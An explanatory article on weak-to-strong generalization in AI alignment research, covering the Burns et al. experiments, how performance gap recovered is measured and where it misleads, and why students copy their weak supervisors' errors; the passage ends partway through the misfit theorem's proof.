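# Why weak-to-strong training recovers only part of the performance gap: immature methods, a poor analogy or a real ceiling

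## The weak-to-strong experiment and the gap it left

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine-learning model, trained only on the answers of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model that taught it. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023 and proposed it as a way to study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The capable model is usually still less accurate than it would be if it had trained on correct answers. This gap could mean that the training methods are crude, that the experiment is a poor copy of human supervision, or that imperfect answers do not contain enough information to do better.

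Developers train modern language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and picks up broad knowledge by doing so. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They usually fine-tune chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two responses, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

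The recipe works when people can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when they no longer can. Their example is an assistant writing a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Many of the reviewer's judgments might still be right, so people could still provide weak supervision. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that AI vastly smarter than people could arrive within ten years. Anthropic, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), used much the same example of unreadable code and added that models were already generating vast amounts of code.

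This problem is hard to study by experiment. In 2023 no broadly superhuman model existed, and nobody could have graded the work of one. Burns and colleagues describe most earlier research as either theory and toy problems that addressed the difficulty directly, or experiments in which people supervised the models of the day, where the difficulty hardly arises. They proposed having a small model supervise a large one, with the small model standing in for the human and the large model for the superhuman system. The supervisor is then weaker than its student, as a person would be, but researchers can still measure how well the student does because they already have the answers to the tasks.

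Weak-to-strong training pushes the student to reproduce its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, so a student that trains perfectly should be exactly as bad as its supervisor and recover none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues agree that, with unlimited data, plain training on the weak answers should end in perfect imitation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original finding as counterintuitive for the same reason.

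Weak supervision may work because the student already has knowledge from pretraining. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned, in some form, to tell whether code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to show the student which task to do, rather than teach it how. Alignment researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to use knowledge it already has.

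### The three steps

Each run of the experiment produces three trained models, and the comparison between them is the result.

Researchers first create the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on clean labels, meaning labels known to be correct. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, kept questions that shared a premise on the same side of the split, and trained the supervisor on one half. The supervisor then labelled the other half, and its predictions, errors included, became the weak labels. On questions from its own training half, the supervisor could have repeated memorised answers, which would have made the labels more accurate than its predictions on new questions. The weak labels for these tasks were also soft, meaning that they recorded probabilities. The supervisor might give a probability of 0.7 where a hard label would just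 record "correct".

The researchers then fine-tune the strong student, a larger pretrained model, on the weak labels. The baseline method, usually called naive fine-tuning, uses a standard loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and does not correct for the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained for two passes through the data and decided when to stop by checking the student against further weak labels. Clean labels would have given a better stopping point, but a person supervising a superhuman model would not have any.

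The last model, the strong ceiling, is another copy of the same large model, fine-tuned on clean labels. Burns and colleagues intend its score to correspond, at least intuitively, to "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

The experiment uses clean labels to train the supervisor and the ceiling model and to score all three models, but not to train the student. However, Burns and colleagues say they checked results against clean labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

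The main experiments used only models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

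PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student has covered 10 of the 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. On a test of 1,000 questions, the student trained on weak labels makes 100 fewer mistakes than the supervisor, which is half the reduction that clean labels would have produced.

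A student that copies its supervisor perfectly also scores 60%, so its PGR is 0. The PGR is 1 if the student matches the ceiling and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

### What naive fine-tuning recovered

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on three kinds of task. For the first, they used 22 public language datasets on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning, logical inference between sentences and sentiment. They converted every dataset into yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of each answer so that guessing would score 50%. A multiple-choice question became several yes-or-no questions, each asking whether one candidate answer was right.

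Naive fine-tuning did rather well on these datasets. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their supervisors were very weak and had used many orders of magnitude less compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it was about 25%. These figures are medians across the datasets, and individual datasets varied a good deal.

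The rise with student size is encouraging. If people one day supervise systems far more capable than themselves, they will want a method that works better as the student improves.

In chess, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew, for any given supervisor. The task was to find the best move in a puzzle position, given the game so far as a list of moves. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, then labelled each of another 50,000 for the student with the single move it rated most likely. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but passed 40% with larger ones when the student was not too far ahead of them. Training on weak labels left some large students with much weaker supervisors worse at the puzzles than the same models with no puzzle fine-tuning. Those models already had some chess ability because their pretraining data included chess games.

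The results were poorest on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align chatbots. Burns and colleagues used the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each item contains a conversation, two possible responses and a human labeller's choice between them, and the model has to predict the choice. The supervisor trained on half of the comparisons and labelled the rest. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the difference in compute between student and supervisor was small.

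In nearly every setting, the student beat its supervisor but a large part of the performance gap remained. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They left open why the language tasks went so much better than reward modelling, listing it as a question for future research.

The pattern also appears in models other than OpenAI's. EleutherAI's interpretability team repeated the experiment with open models, using one with half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5 0.5B) to supervise one with eight billion (Llama 3 8B). The students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that had a gap to recover. On four others, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all close to perfect. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a different pair of open models judge chat responses, mathematical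 solutions and code. Most of the standard methods they tried had a PGR of around 0.2. *Trust Functions* (2026) also describes a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

A PGR of 0.1 or 0.5 doesn't show why the student recovered only part of the performance gap. The three main explanations lead to different next steps. If the methods are immature, the next step is more work on training methods; if the experiment is a poor analogy, it is a different experiment; and if the ceiling is real, it is a search for better information than weak supervisors can give.

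According to the method explanation, the weak labels and the pretrained student together already contain the information needed to recover more of the gap, but naive fine-tuning wastes it. A standard loss penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's answer, whether or not the supervisor was right, so it can push the student away from a correct answer that its pretraining favours. If that is correct, researchers should be able to recover more of the gap by changing only the training procedure and keeping the same supervisor, labels and student.

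There is good evidence that this sometimes works. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on language tasks from 25% to nearly 80% for the pairing with the largest gap between teacher and student. An automated search by AI agents at Anthropic later raised PGR on one dataset from 0.23 to 0.97. But EleutherAI found no consistent gain from relabelling the data with the student's own predictions, altering the loss in several ways or filtering out suspect labels by several methods. The team suggested that plain training might already be close to eliciting everything the student knew about those tasks.

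A method that recovers more of the gap from the same labels proves that the earlier shortfall, for those models and that task, was partly due to the earlier method. Repeated failures prove much less, since the next idea may work. EleutherAI makes this point about its own results, and notes that the confidence term seems to become effective only with larger models than it used.

According to the analogy explanation, the figures describe small language models teaching larger ones, and a person supervising a superhuman system differs from this in ways that change the outcome. Burns and colleagues raised this worry themselves and listed several such differences. If the explanation is right, PGR will change when researchers make the setup more realistic, but it could rise or fall. A future model trained on a great deal of human writing might copy human errors very easily, in which case today's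 results are too optimistic. If human errors turned out to be more haphazard than those of a small model, a student could average them out more easily, and today's results would be too pessimistic.

Two of the paper's side experiments are examples of such a test. One addressed the suspicion that the language models had an unfair advantage because their pretraining text already contained people doing the tasks, or similar ones. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images alone, without category labels. Weak-to-strong generalization still occurred. AlexNet scored 56.6% on the test images. One student scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%, and a more capable student had a PGR of 41.5%.

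Generalization almost disappeared in the other test, where the researchers made the supervisor trivially easy to imitate. They ended every language question with a sentence that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's own. With naive fine-tuning, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 because the student learned to copy the stated verdict. The test is deliberately extreme, and no one proposes to supervise superhuman models this way. But it shows that how easily the student can predict its supervisor can determine whether the student generalizes at all.

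The analogy explanation, unlike the other two, casts doubt on the relevance of good results as well as bad ones. If small models are poor stand-ins for people, a PGR of 1 in the laboratory may be weak evidence about human supervision, and so may a PGR of 0.1.

The remaining explanation is a real ceiling, where imperfect labels lack some of the information the student needs. For example, a supervisor might prefer the longer of two responses whenever it is unsure. Its labels would fit the hypothesis that length makes a response better, but they would fit equally well the hypothesis that length is irrelevant and the supervisor is biased. More labels from the same supervisor would not show which hypothesis is right. The student could learn the right one only if its pretraining happened to favour it.

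In statistics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that the value of a weak supervisor to its student is not identified in a simple mathematical setting. They study students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, and construct two versions of the truth in which the inputs and the supervisors' predictions are identical. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a mean squared error one unit higher than the supervisor's in one version and three units lower in the other. A researcher with unlimited unlabelled data and any number of trial students could not tell which version applies, so any rule for deciding between them without clean labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

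Li and Cai also show that clean labels settle which supervisor the student should learn from. The number needed depends on how much uncertainty the other data leave about that choice, and it can be small even when the student is a large and complicated model. So if the ceiling explanation is right, no method with the same information will do better, but a method with some added clean information will. The proof covers only linear learners and the choice of supervisor. It does not establish how high the ceiling is for a language model on a real task, or whether current methods are close to it.

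The phrase "the same information" covers the weak labels, the unlabeled inputs, whatever the student learned in pretraining, and any clean labels that researchers consult along the way. A team that tries fifty methods and keeps the one with the best test score has used clean labels to choose it, even if no student trained on them.

Researchers can also mistake a limit of particular methods for a limit of the labels. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, treat the strong model's output as a mixture of hidden "concepts" and alignment as a change in the mixture's proportions. Under these assumptions, training directly on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. So does label refinement, in which the strong model uses the weak labels as hints to write new labels and then trains on those. But Somerstep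 and colleagues describe another procedure that converges on the right answer using the same data, which shows that, in their setup, the data contain the necessary information and the two familiar methods fail to extract it. They present this procedure as an idealised construction, probably impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

All three explanations can contribute to a single result. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, a naively fine-tuned student 65% and the ceiling 80%, for a PGR of 0.25. Suppose also that the best possible method would bring the student to 75% with the same labels, and that only clean labels could take it further. Then the method accounts for 10 of the student's 15 missing points and the labels for the other 5. Both figures could change if a person replaced the small model as supervisor, because a person would make different mistakes and the student might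 be better or worse at copying them.

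## What performance gap recovered measures and when it misleads

It makes sense to check that PGR has measured a shortfall properly before dividing the shortfall among causes. PGR combines three scores, each from a separately trained model on a finite test. The supervisor's score sets the scale's 0 and the ceiling's score sets its 1. A noisy score or an odd choice of reference point can make a student look excellent when the weak labels taught it very little, and the reverse also happens.

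### Small gaps and noisy scores

Suppose luck on the test raises the student's score by one percentage point. This raises PGR by 1/20, or 0.05, if the ceiling is 20 points above the supervisor, but by 1/2 if the ceiling is only 2 points above, which is enough to move PGR from 0.5 to 1.

Accuracy scores are commonly off by a percentage point. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will score more than 1.3 points above or below that on about a third of 1,000-question tests. The three models usually answer the same questions, so some of this error cancels when we subtract one score from another, but randomness in training adds more.

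Errors in the other two scores also affect PGR. If the gap is g points and PGR is p, a one-point error in the ceiling's score moves PGR by about p/g, and a one-point error in the supervisor's score moves it by about (1 − p)/g. If PGR is 0.5 and all three scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the standard deviation of PGR is about 0.06 for a gap of 20 points. The same formula gives 0.6 for a gap of 2 points, but it is unreliable for a gap that small because the measured gap will be negative about 8% of the time.

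*Trust Functions* gives a real example, using a measure called "recovery" that has the same form as PGR but sets zero at the student's score before fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a student with 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B) scored 86.7% before fine-tuning and 88.6% after fine-tuning on clean labels, a gap of 1.9 points. Fine-tuning on weak labels instead gave scores from 84.1% to 89.5%, depending on how the researchers chose which labels to use. Because the gap was so small, that 5.4-point range in accuracy became a range in recovery from −137% to +147%.

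EleutherAI left out the four datasets on which all three models were nearly perfect. This was sensible, because PGR is meaningless when the performance gap it divides by is close to zero. Even so, the team had to crop some points with extremely low PGRs out of one of its charts.

Another difference is that EleutherAI calculated PGR from the area under the ROC curve (AUC), whereas Burns and colleagues used accuracy on the language tasks. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A model can rank examples well but set the cutoff between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place, which lowers its accuracy without changing its AUC. PGR generally changes when we switch from accuracy to AUC, though not when we switch from accuracy to error rate. The two teams' figures for a given dataset are therefore not strictly comparable.

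### What a median leaves out

The main language results from Burns and colleagues are medians over 22 datasets. A median makes sense here because PGR has no lower limit, and one dataset with a tiny gap can distort a mean. But PGRs of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 have the same median as PGRs of −1, 0.5 and 1, and the difference matters to anyone who plans to rely on weak supervision.

PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, which does happen. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies supervisors that label data unlike the data they learned from. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of image corruption in ImageNet-C, a benchmark of deliberately degraded photographs, so the median PGR over those 19 must also be negative. If the student had done worse on only 9, the median would have been positive, and readers could not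 have detected those failures from it.

The way researchers combine results across datasets can affect the reported recovery more than the training method does. *Trust Functions* gives separate results for five multiple-choice benchmarks. One of its students is OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, supervised by a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. After naive fine-tuning, the student recovered 102%, 86%, 59%, 59% and −77% of the performance gap on the five benchmarks, with a median of 59% and a mean of 46%. The paper's summary figure is 12%, because it averages the accuracies before taking the ratio.

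The outlier is OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where fine-tuning on weak labels lowered the student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%. The paper's way of averaging gives 12% with this benchmark and 70% without it, for the same student and training method.

### A ceiling that moves

The ceiling is the score of one strong model after one training recipe on one set of labels, though it is meant to represent the model's full ability on the task. Changing the model, the recipe or the labels changes the ceiling.

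Burns and colleagues encountered this problem in reward modelling. They gave their students extra training on the text of the conversations and responses, without the human preferences, and the students improved. Models trained on clean labels also improved with this extra training, so the researchers gave it to the ceiling model too before calculating PGR. Had they kept the old ceiling, they would have counted a general improvement in the strong model as a success for weak supervision.

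A higher ceiling can also give the more accurate of two students the lower PGR. In the AlexNet experiment, one student classified 64.2% of the test images correctly and the other 60.7%. The first had the lower PGR because its ceiling was 74.9%, compared with 63.7% for the second.

PGR also depends on how much data the ceiling model was trained on. In the chess experiments in *Trust Functions*, Qwen3-4B solved 28.4% of test puzzles after training on 10,000 clean labels, 38.7% after 25,000 and 36.3% after 50,000. The naively trained student solved 27.0% after training on 50,000 weak labels from a supervisor that solved 6.9%. *Trust Functions* does not report PGR, so the PGR figures for its experiments are calculated here from its published accuracies. This student's PGR is 0.68 against the 50,000-label ceiling and 0.63 against the 25,000-label ceiling. The 50,000-label ceiling matches the student's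 number of labels, but the 25,000-label ceiling is arguably closer to what the strong model can do, since doubling the number of correct labels should not normally make a model worse, and the drop may be due to noise or the training settings.

PGR can exceed 1. On the same puzzles, the larger Qwen3-14B solved 39.9% after training on clean labels and 44.1% after training on weak labels that a filter had judged trustworthy, a PGR of 1.13. But the filter also changed which puzzles the student trained on, so this result doesn't show that weak labels are better training data than clean ones. When the researchers restored the clean labels on the filtered puzzles, the ceiling rose to 43.6% and PGR fell to 1.01.

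The tiny remaining advantage may come from flaws in the clean labels. Only one move per puzzle is labeled correct, but a chess engine rated many of the supervisor's supposedly wrong moves above that move. If the labels are flawed, a model trained on them is a poor upper limit.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object to the usual ceiling because the supervisor may know things that the student does not. They used four small models to supervise three larger ones on 15 of the language tasks from the original study. Students trained on weak labels correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues conclude that the students had learned something from their supervisors beyond what training on clean labels would have brought out.

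They therefore propose a higher ceiling, the share of questions that either the supervisor or the usual ceiling model gets right. This raises the average ceiling from 86.3% to 89.2%. PGR, again calculated here from the published averages, falls from 0.46 to 0.33.

The criticism is fair, but the new ceiling is probably too high. The original versions of these tasks were yes-or-no questions, so a supervisor gets some answers right by luck, and a student can't be trained to guess right on the same questions. Some of the 42.2% may also be luck, because a second copy of the ceiling model, trained on the same clean labels in a different order, would get some of the first copy's mistakes right too.

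Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the ceiling in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*. The upper reference point for their "reasoning gap recovered" is the strong model after reinforcement learning, while their weak-to-strong student learns by imitating a weaker model's written reasoning. The measure is useful for deciding whether imitation can replace reinforcement learning, which takes more compute. But the two models differ in both training method and source of supervision, so the measure cannot show which difference caused a shortfall.

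### Where to put the zero

Performance gap recovered (PGR) uses the supervisor's score as its baseline, so it counts abilities the student had before training as gains from the weak labels.

Consider OLMo2-7B, another student of the 1-billion-parameter supervisor in *Trust Functions*. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the supervisor scored 43.1%. The student scored 65.1% with no fine-tuning at all, 69.3% after naive fine-tuning on weak labels and 73.8% after fine-tuning on clean labels. Its PGR, calculated here, is

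(69.3 − 43.1) / (73.8 − 43.1) = 26.2 / 30.7 = 0.85.

This looks like a very good result. But the untrained student, meaning the pretrained model before any fine-tuning, already does well on the same formula:

(65.1 − 43.1) / (73.8 − 43.1) = 22.0 / 30.7 = 0.72.

The student had a PGR of 0.72 before it was trained on any weak labels. Weak supervision then added 4.2 points of accuracy, 48% of the 8.7 points still available.

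The 13-billion-parameter student is a more extreme case. Its PGR is 0.83, almost the same as the smaller student's, but its untrained score of 73.8% already corresponds to a PGR of 0.81. Naive fine-tuning raised that score by only 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points, so recovery measured from the untrained student was 12%.

The 7-billion-parameter student finished 4.5 points below its ceiling under both measures. PGR compares that shortfall with the 30.7 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so it looks small, whereas recovery compares it with the 8.7 points that clean labels could add, which means the student missed about half of the possible gain.

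Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their supervisors on clean labels, but the OLMo2 supervisor had no such training. The same small model scores 49.6% when fine-tuned on clean labels. PGR counts the supervisor's score as zero, so the untrained supervisor's lower score makes both students' PGRs higher than they would have been in the original setup.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) can be well above zero even when training on weak labels makes the student worse. On OpenBookQA, the 13-billion-parameter student lost 11.2 points through this training, but its PGR is still 0.45.

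The untrained student is one possible baseline for measuring recovery. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) uses this baseline in a related setting, where models train on easy questions with correct answers and are then tested on hard ones. Its "supervision gap recovered" is the gain from easy training data divided by the gain from hard training data, and it usually falls between 70% and 100%.

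But an untrained score can be misleadingly low. In the chess experiments, the pretrained models often failed to write a valid move, and *Trust Functions* sets their starting score at 0. Recovery is then the student's score divided by the ceiling's. For OLMo2-7B, recovery is 70%, while PGR for the same student is only 0.35. Some of that 70% must come from learning to write an answer. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, likewise found that Llama 2 70B did notably badly on two sets of mathematics problems before fine-tuning, and took this as a sign that the model had abilities it was not yet using.

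The table collects these cases. The first four numeric columns are accuracies in per cent, the fifth is PGR, and the last is recovery measured from the untrained student.

| Experiment | Supervisor | Untrained student | Weak-label student | Clean-label student | PGR (calculated here) | Recovery from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, five benchmarks | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
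| OLMo2-13B, five benchmarks | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| OLMo2-13B, OpenBookQA only | 33.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 80.0 | 0.45 | −0.77 |
| OLMo2-7B, chess puzzles | 28.5 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Goel and colleagues, average | 79.2 | 75.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

In the last two rows, the supervisor beats the untrained student, so moving the zero from the supervisor's score to the untrained student's makes weak supervision look better. The stricter zero is whichever of the two scores is higher.

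The right baseline depends on the question. The supervisor is the baseline for deciding whether to trust the student over it. Explaining the shortfall requires knowing what the weak labels contributed, which means comparing the trained student with the untrained one.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an "outperforming ratio" to compare the weak-to-strong student with a strong model trained only on the clean labels that were used to train the weak supervisor. A student can have a high PGR and still do worse than this model, in which case it would have been better to train the strong model directly on those labels.

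### What to check before explaining a PGR figure

A PGR figure should be reported with an untrained baseline, and preferably a prompted one, where the model sees instructions and a few worked examples but isn't fine-tuned. The prompted score helps to separate knowing the answer from knowing the format. This also matters for the original results, because the largest models Burns and colleagues used could already do many of the language tasks when prompted.

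Training can also improve a student for reasons unrelated to the labels. Earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are spurious. *Trust Functions* addresses this concern by testing a Llama model on mathematics. Naive training on weak answers had recovered more than 70% of the possible gain with Qwen students, but it lowered the Llama model's score from 45.8% to 43.0%. The supervisor and the problems also differed, so this does not prove that the Qwen gains were unrelated to the labels. Training a student on deliberately meaningless labels would be a more direct check.

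Researchers should also train each model several times with different random seeds, which determine, for example, the order of the training examples. *Trust Functions* tests whether its filtered students differ from students trained on clean labels by counting the questions that only one of the two gets right. This is a sound way to account for luck in the test questions, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

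Testing on many datasets helps, but it can still leave a comparison between methods inconclusive. In EleutherAI's experiments, adding a loss term that rewards confidence did better than the standard loss on 16 of 21 datasets. But a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.135, meaning that if the term made no difference on average, an average advantage at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

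Papers should report the raw accuracies of the supervisor, the untrained student, the trained student and the ceiling separately for each dataset. Readers can then recalculate PGR with a different baseline or ceiling, as above. When the uncertainty in the gap is as large as the gap itself, it would be better not to report PGR.

Finally, researchers should not use the test set to choose a method. If a team tries fifty equally good methods and measures each one's accuracy with an independent error of one point, the highest measured accuracy will be about 2.2 points too high on average. That adds 0.11 to PGR when the gap is 20 points and 0.45 when it is 5.

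Milder forms of this are common. For chess, *Trust Functions* reports each model's best accuracy over three ways of generating its answers. Burns and colleagues warn that their best test accuracies during training may be slightly too high for the same reason. On the language tasks, they found that choosing when to stop training by clean test labels raised PGR by 10 percentage points over choosing by weak labels. The risk grows when automated researchers can submit repeated attempts to the same test. EleutherAI's arrangement is safer, at least for the stopping point, because the team chose it with weak labels on one set of questions and scored the student with clean labels on another. To compare many methods fairly, a team would need to pick the winner, then score it once on questions the team had not used before.

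## How the student picks up its supervisor's errors

With enough data and capacity, a student trained by naive fine-tuning would imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. The student can therefore outperform its supervisor only if it fails to learn something its training rewards.

Suppose a supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no test questions right, and its student gives a different answer on 250. If the supervisor was wrong on 200 of those 250, the student is right on those 200 and wrong on the other 50. The student then scores 850, and it has copied 100 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes.

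The agreement rate alone shows some of this copying. A perfectly accurate student would agree with this supervisor on exactly 700 questions. This student agrees on 750, so it must have copied at least 50 mistakes. In language tasks, chess and reward modelling, Burns and colleagues found that agreement under naive fine-tuning was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

Goel and colleagues give a more direct figure. Their students were correct on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. If each question had two possible answers, as in the original versions of these tasks, the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. Some of those answers may be ordinary errors rather than copying. But these students trained with a loss designed to discourage copying, so naive fine-tuning might well have done worse.

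### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

Weak-to-strong students can overfit by learning their supervisor's habits, which then carry over to questions the students have never seen. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises particular training examples, often over many passes through the data.

Burns and colleagues tracked the student's accuracy on clean labels during training on the reward-modelling task. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the student had seen all the data once.

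They then measured how much better the student would have done if training had stopped at its best point, as judged by clean labels. Stopping there typically raised PGR by around 5 percentage points on reward modelling, and it raised PGR by 15 points on the language tasks.

The weak labels were good enough to produce a better student partway through the run, but further training on the same labels made it worse. So those 5 or 15 points were lost because of the training procedure.

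Losses from training past the peak are also only part of the shortfall. Students on the reward-modelling task usually recovered about 10% of the gap, so even stopping at the peak would leave most of it. The student may already have learned some of its supervisor's errors by then, along with the task.

More surprisingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them and were trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data are limited.

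This finding overlaps with the accuracy results, because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means being right. It is also compatible with overfitting being worse when the gap between supervisor and student is large. A large student may reach a high peak accuracy, lose some of it as it learns the supervisor's errors, and still finish with fewer of those errors than a small student.

### Why stopping early can help

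*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a model simple enough to solve. The supervisor and student are both networks with a fixed random first layer, and training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor has limited width and fits the truth as well as that width allows. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero and learns from the supervisor's predictions.

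Such a student learns broad patterns faster than fine detail. If the truth is a broad pattern and much of the supervisor's error is fine detail, then for a period the student has learned most of the truth but little of the error. If training never stops, the student ends up with exactly the supervisor's error.

Even stopping training at the best possible time recovers only part of the gap. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error is never less than the square of the supervisor's. With a supervisor error of 0.1, the student's error is at least 0.01. Clean labels would eventually bring this student's error to zero, so PGR calculated from errors is at most (0.1 − 0.01)/0.1, or 0.9. With a supervisor error of 0.5, PGR is at most 0.5. Weaker supervisors therefore leave a larger share of the gap unrecovered.

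The student can approach this limit when the truth has a single level of complexity. When the truth mixes simple and complex patterns, Oliveira and Paquette show that the best time to stop training can differ from one part to another. Stopping early enough to avoid the supervisor's errors can then mean stopping before the student has learned the harder parts of the task. Real tasks are probably closer to this mixed case. But real students don't start from zero, and their pretraining may supply what the supervisor missed.

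*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar early gain followed by a plateau, this time for a student whose pretraining has already brought it close to the truth. The paper's inequality guarantees a net pull towards the truth only while the student's distance from it exceeds φ/μ. Here μ measures how strongly clean labels would pull the student towards the truth, and φ is an upper limit on how far the supervisor's errors distort that pull. More data from the same supervisor changes neither μ nor φ.

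*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds that a student with a limited sample can improve on its supervisor without early stopping, but that early stopping produces the gain when weakly labelled data are abundant. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists greater student capacity and heavier regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated fits) as other explanations in the literature for the gain.

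### The same error rate with different errors

If copying is the problem, the kind of mistake should matter as well as the number. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial supervisors.

In one experiment, the supervisors and the student were simple linear classifiers trained on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for SciQ questions. The supervisors could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The student did not improve substantially on its supervisors, and it agreed with them considerably more often than they were correct.

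The researchers then replaced these labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the original supervisors' accuracy. The student was now substantially more accurate than its labels. Nothing about a question predicts whether its label has been flipped, so the student can't learn a rule that reproduces the errors. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the labels across many similar questions are right, and the student learns the majority answer.

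A third version combined the two by randomly flipping some of the labels from one limited supervisor. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

They also fine-tuned students on several sets of labels, each made by flipping some clean labels to match the error rate of a real weak model. Some sets had errors on random questions, others on the longest or shortest questions, and others on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between the sets.

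The type of error also affected how training progressed. Students often improved for a while and then overfitted when the errors came from a real weak model. They overfitted much faster when the errors fell on the longest questions, which is an easy rule to learn. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what its student will achieve. This affects how we interpret the original experiments, because researchers can get an excellent PGR simply by choosing random errors. Burns and colleagues point out that random errors would be a bad model of human supervision, because people make systematic mistakes and a student may find some of them easy to learn.

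### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make the connection between copying and improvement exact in a simple setting. They study tasks with numerical answers and measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. Their theorem is

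student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit.

The theorem needs three assumptions. First, the student must be able to represent the truth exactly. Second, the functions it can learn must form a convex set, meaning it can also learn any weighted average of two of them. Convexity holds, for example, when researchers freeze a pretrained network and train only a final linear layer. Third, the student must find the function in this set that fits the weak labels most closely over all inputs, not just over a training sample.

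The proof treats every function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The functions that the student can learn form a region that contains the truth but usually not the supervisor. Training moves the student to the point in that region nearest the supervisor.

The supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step from the student towards the truth would also lead closer to the supervisor. Convexity guarantees that this step stays inside the region, so the student would not have been the nearest point to the supervisor. Because the angle is at least 90 degrees, Pythagoras's theorem implies that the supervisor's error (its squared distance from the truth) is at least the sum of the misfit (the squared distance between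 supervisor and student) and the student's error (its squared distance from the truth).

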